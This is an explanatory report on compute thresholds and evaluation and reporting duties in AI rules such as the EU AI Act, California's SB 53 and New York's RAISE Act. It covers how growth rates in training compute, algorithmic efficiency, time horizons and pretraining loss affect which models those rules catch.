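# Standards for AI evaluation and reporting as training compute grows

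## What are these standards, and why does growth matter to them?

Standards for AI evaluation and reporting are rules about which AI models a developer must test, what it must tell a public authority about them, and when. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Others are safety policies that companies wrote for themselves, and a few are only proposals for agreements between developers. Most target frontier models, which can mean either the most capable models at a given time or those with the largest training runs. These are often, but not always, the same models.

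Nearly every such rule contains a number, whether an amount of computing power, a period in months or a multiple of some earlier value. Computing power and capabilities both grow fast, so a number that works one year may not work two years later. A rule's growth assumption is the rate of growth that its drafters state or take for granted when they choose the number, so even a rule that never mentions growth has one.

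### Evaluations, reports and capability thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Others are closer to experiments. When Anthropic evaluated its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for biological risk, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the independent evaluator METR, describes these tests.

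The AI Act places extra duties, including evaluation, on providers of systemic-risk models, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, these providers should test a model before first placing it on the market. They should also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

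A report to an authority is information that a developer must send to a public body, usually by a deadline. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model has the capabilities that define the systemic-risk category, or once the provider knows that it will. Incidents can also require a report. In California, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shortens the deadline to 24 hours and widens the choice of authority.

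A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty or a safeguard. One of Anthropic's, as METR quotes it, is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI requires itself to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches its "High" level. SB 53 lets companies choose their thresholds but requires large ones to publish a framework describing how they define and assess them.

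### What compute measures

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP counts measure total work, like kilometres on an odometer, while a chip's rating in FLOP per second is a speed. For example, Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

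The amounts of compute named in laws are far larger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated their cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* On Nvidia's later H100 chip, running at 40% of its rated speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for about 145 days. At $2 per chip-hour, a 2024 price, that costs $69 million, and Clark adds 50% for bugs and failed runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much.

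In pretraining, one stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of data. Its pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. The error on each piece is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a lower loss is better. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. A developer can therefore use smaller runs to forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it.

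Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers or completed work. Using the finished model is called inference. Every question someone asks takes compute, which the training count leaves out. Researchers at Epoch AI observe in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that heavier use of reinforcement learning and of compute for inference arrived within the same few months as "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer.

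A model's capability depends on its training methods, which improve over time, as well as on compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those at the reference date has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

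A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, is a rough guide to risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They still recommend compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, with evaluations then determining which safeguards those models need. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data.

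### From yearly growth to doubling time

Some people quote growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, it has grown by a factor of g^t after t years. It has doubled when g^t = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln g. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Heim and Koessler give a growth rate of 4× a year for training compute since 2010, which means a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 6.0 months. At 5× a year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months. Replacing ln 2 (0.693) with ln 10 gives the time for compute to grow tenfold, as it would from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to one of 10^26.

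| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 24 months | 80 months | 2.8× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 20 months | 64× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 17 months | 125× |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 10 months | 4,096× |

The top row is roughly Moore's Law, the pace that training compute followed before 2010. The doubling times for 4× and 5× annual growth differ by less than a month, but from the same starting point, 5× growth produces almost twice as much compute after three years.

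### What a growth assumption does in a rule

An assumption about growth in training compute determines who falls under the rule, when a model needs testing again, and what counts as abnormal progress.

The most familiar issue is coverage, meaning which models a rule applies to. Lawmakers want to cover models that nobody has built yet, so they cannot list them by name. *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines "high-impact capabilities", the mark of a systemic-risk model, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises whenever a better model comes out. The Act also sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has such capabilities. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a run that equalled the largest when lawmakers chose the threshold has a quarter of the frontier's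 compute one year later and a sixteenth after two. The threshold can keep up with the definition only if growth is slow or somebody revises it in time. *Article 51* in the same edition gives the Commission that task, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

Growth matters for retesting because developers keep changing a model after its first evaluation, which makes the results outdated. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) recorded two triggers for a full round of tests at Anthropic: a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. During continuous fine-tuning, the compute trigger comes first if effective compute grows more than fourfold in six months, a rate of sixteenfold a year. If it grows more slowly, the six-month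 trigger comes first.

When a standard requires a new test each time effective compute grows by a set multiple, faster growth brings the next test sooner. With a fixed interval, faster growth instead means a larger increase in compute between tests. Over six months, effective compute doubles if it is growing 4× a year and quadruples if it is growing 16× a year.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets each company choose when to run lighter tests, in terms such as elapsed time or training compute, if it justifies the choice. The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).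 The Code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

METR counts the automation of AI research among the most common threats in company policies. The worry is that AI would speed up AI development. Detecting a speed-up requires a baseline for normal progress and a definition of "faster". Suppose the baseline is 4× a year and a policy applies when progress becomes twice as fast. If "twice as fast" means twice the yearly factor, the trigger is 8× a year, or a doubling time of four months. If it means half the doubling time, the trigger is 16× a year, or a doubling time of three months. Total growth at these two rates differs by a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three.

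The baseline also depends on the scale. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks. Different scales can lead to different conclusions about whether progress in the same period was abnormal. Around the arrival of reasoning models, Epoch AI found an acceleration on other metrics but none on an index it built from WeirdML V2, which a single straight trend fit best. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

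### Two ways for a fixed number to fail

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models that no longer matter, miss capable models that needed less compute, or do both. Suppose lawmakers set the threshold at the compute of the largest training run to date, and the largest runs then grow fourfold a year while algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. Two years later, the largest run uses sixteen times the threshold, and developers well behind the leaders routinely cross it and owe the same reports. Matching the original frontier model now takes only a ninth of the threshold, so a developer can do it while staying well below the threshold.

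As compute gets cheaper, smaller companies also cross any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Clark predicted from the cost figures alone that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated.

No single correction fixes both faults. Raising the threshold sixteenfold in the example would focus the rule on the largest runs again, but it would also exempt many additional capable models. Lowering it to a ninth would have the opposite effect. The right direction depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule targets a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because the ability stays dangerous however far the leading models advance. If the purpose is to watch the leading developers,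 the threshold should rise with the largest runs. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it either way and do not think the right direction is obvious. Their reasons for raising it include the burden on small developers, the possibility that models above the threshold may prove less risky than its drafters feared, and the possibility that societies may become better at coping with misuse.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary. They advise settling the policy goal first and keeping the means to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. The AI Act also allows corrections for individual models without changing the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission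 may designate a model below the threshold as presenting one.

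## How fast are training compute and capabilities growing?

People who set thresholds need a growth rate whether the thresholds should rise or fall, but published rates vary widely. Much of the variation comes from whether researchers measure the computation used in training or the capabilities of the resulting models. Since 2023, these have often grown at very different rates.

### Training compute

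In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing about 11.5× a year. They estimated the number of operations used to train a small set of well-known systems, plotted the estimates against time on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017.

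The trend did not last. If it had, the largest training run at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 would have used more than 500,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly a hundred times AlphaGo Zero's. Amodei and Hernandez had measured a period in which developers went from a couple of graphics chips to large clusters. Developers can make that jump only once, and further growth depends on bigger budgets and new data centres, which take time.

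Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute is growing 4× to 5× a year, based on data going back to 2010. Its researchers estimate the training compute of notable models, keep the results in a public database, and fit a line to them. The estimated growth rate varies within that range depending on which models they include, for example every notable model or only the largest at each date.

Developers often keep training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's rated speed, the length of the run, and the share of the rated speed that the chips reach in practice. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives leaked figures of around 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, those chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full rated speed, or 2.6 × 10^25 at the 40% that Clark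 assumed for a newer chip. Assuming 50% instead of 30% raises any such estimate by two thirds, which matters for a model near a legal threshold.

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, and the length of the training run, so its growth can be broken down into these three factors. Epoch AI attributes most of the increase since 2018 to larger numbers of chips, with longer runs and faster chips contributing less. In a hypothetical example, a developer that uses twice as many chips, each 1.4 times as fast, for 1.5 times as long gets 4.2 times the compute.

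Chip supply has already interrupted the trend at OpenAI. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, but also needed them for experiments and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Increasing compute a hundredfold every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years might be feasible, but would still require about fivefold growth a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

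### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability level.

Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, so they compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) did this using more than 200 results that language models from 2012 to 2023 achieved on two standard collections of text. It modeled loss as a function of C × a^t, where C is training compute, t is time in years and a is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8× a year, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3× to 1.8× a year).

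*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency grows roughly 6× a year. This time Ho and colleagues measured capability instead of loss, using a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare two models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. This method would be expected to give a higher figure than one based on loss, because better reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores, and so counts as efficiency, but has no effect on a pretrained model's loss.

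Several well-known estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance are close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) lists a halving every eight months (about 2.8× a year) from Epoch AI, about 4× a year from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and about 3× a year from Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because only Epoch AI measured training compute at a fixed level of performance. Amodei offered his number as a guess, and Gundlach and colleagues derived theirs from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

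Experiments that hold more things constant give lower figures. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Its evidence includes the records of a public competition to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, let the data vary too. They took an openly published training recipe and a public text dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the models had learned from different data, comparing their loss on a fixed text would have been unfair, so Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0× gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7× gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them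 gives about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year.

Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large runs. Small models have little capacity and benefit greatly from carefully filtered text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that model research contributed mainly by preventing the failures that appear as clusters and models grow, which made very large runs possible. That contribution can't be measured in an experiment at a fixed small scale.

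Small experiments can understate progress because some methods help little until training runs are large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller size would record almost no progress.

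The top of the range comes from measuring how quickly later models match a level that a frontier model reached first. Developers of later models can use shortcuts that the first developer did not have, such as training on a stronger model's outputs. A catch-up rate is therefore suitable for a rule about who can obtain a dangerous ability, but it would exaggerate progress at the frontier.

Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model whose parameters anyone can download, with about 50 times less compute. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a gain that large would take more than three and a half years.

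### Time horizons and benchmark scores

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's chance of success against the time a skilled human needs for each task, and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It then fits a line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against release date and calculates a doubling time from the slope.

Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that in March 2025 METR used 170 tasks to measure the time horizons of 13 models, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that each could complete. GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that took a person more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. If growth continued, METR projected, models would reach a month of human work,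 or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

The task suite soon had too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks, including 31 that were eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the original suite. The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty on recent models. The estimates also changed, mainly because the tasks were different and because repeated runs of the same model vary.

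Capabilities then grew faster than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits forecasts from early 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making the forecasts, the researcher considered them much too conservative. On 20 November METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. At the original seven-month doubling time, the 59-minute horizon of early 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by then.

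These figures depend on the kind of task and the success rate that researchers require. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of task that models could handle inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly than the trend predicted. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks with a clear right answer.

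Broader scores also show a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score in April 2024, compared with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both changes came at roughly the time of the first reasoning models. The two measures only partly confirm each other, because researchers designed the tests behind both with current models in mind, and a shared flaw in those tests could produce an apparent acceleration in both.

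### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gave outsiders their first series of loss figures from a leading developer. The figures cover OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and were part of a proposal that developers agree on limits. Loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

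*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

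Loss has fallen unevenly around this slow trend. At 0.022 a year, the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI achieved it in about one. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

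Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own falling loss curve, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Judged by loss alone, progress nearly stopped between 2023 and 2025, while time horizons kept doubling.

Part of the plateau could come from how error is measured. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model could improve and still show the same average error per token. thezvi reports this concern and Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts the curve is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI concedes it has little held-out data.

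The cause of the steep line matters more for a forecast. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) uses public information to suggest a similar explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several increases in compute could then have followed in quick succession. gw does not insist that this is right, but thinks any other explanation would have to be more convincing.

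It is consistent with the chip shortage that held back GPT-5, and it would mean that much of the steep slope comes from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that AI systems doing research could bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. The loss data alone cannot show which effect will dominate.

A sevenfold change on this scale does not mean that abilities are growing seven times as fast. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss.

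### Why a fitted trend makes a poor forecast

A doubling time is an estimate based on the slope of a line fitted to a few points. The two-line fit to OpenAI's loss data estimates four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from about a dozen models. The steep part covers less than a year.

Estimates for individual models can be just as uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of one recent model. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of growth if horizons double every 3.6 months and 26 months if they double every seven. The newest models have the widest intervals, and because they are at the end of the trend line, they affect its slope most. METR also lacks the capacity to test every release, so some models are missing from the data (METR,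 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

The start date of a trend fit can change the estimated doubling time as much as the data do. Fitting METR's time horizons from 2019 gave a doubling time of seven months, while fitting only recent models gives a much shorter one. Amodei and Hernandez got 3.4 months for compute by starting in 2012, just as researchers began to train on graphics chips in earnest. A later start date shows a change in growth sooner but leaves fewer data points, while an earlier one averages the change with older data. Published error ranges do not cover this choice because they assume a constant growth rate over the chosen period.

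The data points for training compute are often guesses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company trained most of its Claude models of that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. If outside guesses for recent models are too high across the industry, compute has grown more slowly than estimated and efficiency has improved faster, since the models reached their scores with less compute than researchers assumed.

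The hardest problem is that the way developers make progress can change. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the best ECI scores by company (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled and whose models were the frontier for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. A single trend line through the best model at each date therefore combines two accelerations, one at each company.

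According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's speed-up may come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year late. METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the old one and instead attributed most of the gain to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. If the cause is a new training method, Anthropic would go on improving at its new, higher rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate itself could keep rising. A straight line fits the past data about equally well in either case.

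### What two years of growth could mean

Suppose a rule-maker sets numbers in December 2026 that will stay in force until December 2028. The table applies the slow and fast rates above over those two years. For efficiency, it uses Barnett's range and excludes the lower rates from small-scale experiments.

| Quantity | Slow rate | Fast rate | Slow, after two years | Fast, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
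| Compute of the largest run | 4× a year | 5× a year | 16× | 25× |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | falls 3× a year | falls 60× a year | 1/9 | 1/3,600 |
| Time horizon | doubles in 7 months | doubles in 3.6 months | 11× | 102× |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | 0.04 lower | 0.31 lower |

Rule-makers can project compute better than any other quantity. If the largest training run today used 10^26 FLOP, the largest in two years would use between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a threshold set for one end of that range would work tolerably well for the other. This predictability is the strongest argument for basing rules on compute, but the projection assumes that chip supply keeps up and that no developer stops scaling as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

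The compute needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP model is much harder to pin down. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2028. At 6× a year it would reach 2.8 × 10^24, and at 60× a year 2.8 × 10^22. At Clark's 2024 prices, which put 10^26 FLOP at $69 million, training would cost about $7.7 million, $1.9 million or $19,000 respectively. A 60× rate seems very unlikely to last two full years, but 6× would already put the model within reach of a modest start-up. Barnett warns that if efficiency keeps improving unchecked, compute limits will probably stop working at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

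Effective compute grows by the product of the growth rates of compute and efficiency. If compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute rises 144-fold in two years. At 5× and 6×, it rises 900-fold. A developer that has to retest at every fourfold increase would have to run three full rounds of tests over those two years in the slow case and four in the fast one. If it tested every six months instead, effective compute would grow about 3.5-fold between tests in the slow case and 5.5-fold in the fast one.

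At the slow rate, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to about 290 hours, or less than two months of full-time work by METR's count of 167 hours a month. At the fast rate, they would reach about 2,700 hours, or more than 16 months. AI systems would still need a person to set the next task every few weeks at the slow rate, while at the fast rate a single instruction could cover a project longer than an annual reporting period.

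Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and the uncertainty is mostly about when models will reach that level. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months if loss fell at its 2022 to 2025 rate, but less than five months at its rate since February 2026.

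## Which models does a fixed compute threshold catch as time passes?

Training compute has been easier to project than capabilities, and rule-makers in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all wrote a compute threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP into their rules. Both thresholds bore a clear relation to the leading models of 2023, but they no longer do.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

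The higher number dates from October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report it to the US Department of Commerce and share the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time. Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4, released seven months earlier, used about a quarter as much. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to cross the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump revoked the order.

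European negotiators agreed on the AI Act two months after Biden's order and chose 10^25, which GPT-4 had already passed. The lower number fits the Act's systemic-risk category, which is for models that match the most advanced ones available. In December 2023 that meant GPT-4. Above the threshold, a provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, lists these duties. They took effect in August 2025, 20 months after the agreement. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run grows tenfold in 20 months, so the largest runs were more than ten times the threshold before anyone had to comply with it.

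California went back to the higher number in September 2025 with SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the wording of Biden's order. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a developer that only passes the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also review the framework at least once a year, according to the National Law Review.

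New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also uses a compute threshold of 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

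The states define a frontier model using a threshold set in 2023, 10^26 FLOP of training compute. No known model exceeded it when Biden signed his order, but Epoch AI projected that about ten would by the start of 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (April 2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes in the pattern of past years, and counted the models above each threshold.

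A month later Epoch AI published projections using a different method. It first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing hardware and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models' compute, as a fraction of the largest run's, would be distributed as in the past, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the leader. Finally, it sampled as many models from that distribution as it expected developers to release and counted those above the threshold.

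| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. If Epoch AI's central figure grows at a constant rate from 2027 to 2030, it doubles every year and reaches about 120 at the end of 2028. That is about 50% higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but inside their interval. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep dividing compute among models much as they have before, so the forecasts could agree and still both be wrong if developers changed that division together.

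The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster over time because training compute has a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few models near the size of the largest run and many more using a small fraction of its compute. The threshold at first catches only the few largest models, but as the largest runs grow, it becomes a smaller fraction of their compute and catches many more. In Epoch AI's central scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. Compute grows 4.6× a year in this scenario, or about 2,000-fold in five years, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would by then be tiny compared with the largest models.

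The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would keep rising even if investment grew much less than expected. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, compared with $200 billion in the central scenario, and only three models a year come near the frontier. The total still reaches 61 by 2030, because developers that catch up to the leaders' earlier compute levels add to it.

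Whether 165 models is too many depends on what regulators want from the list. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Kumar and Manning's figure for the EU threshold is eight to sixteen times that number. A tenfold higher threshold would only halve the count, and only temporarily. At 4.6× growth a year, a developer's training runs grow tenfold in about 18 months, so a model that the higher threshold would drop from the list today will have a successor above that threshold by then.

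The burden also differs between the laws. In the EU, the full set of duties applies to each additional model unless the provider persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. In California, a small company above the threshold must produce a transparency report, and the law lets the company decide how to assess its risks. A regulator could handle 100 such reports more easily than 100 full risk assessments.

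The forecasts have errors in both directions. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and it counts a base model and its later versions as one. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by further training V3, as a single model. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Counting only notable models also leaves out many once a threshold is far behind the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. However, many entries depend on outsiders' estimates of compute, which have been too high for Anthropic's models, and such errors can make the count too high.

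### Frontier models below the threshold

According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws, many of them well below, even though some advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said this is because algorithmic progress has contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so total compute now predicts a model's capabilities much less well than pretraining loss does.

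Anthropic's total of under 10^26 includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a later clarification by McCandlish. This matters because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, as the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

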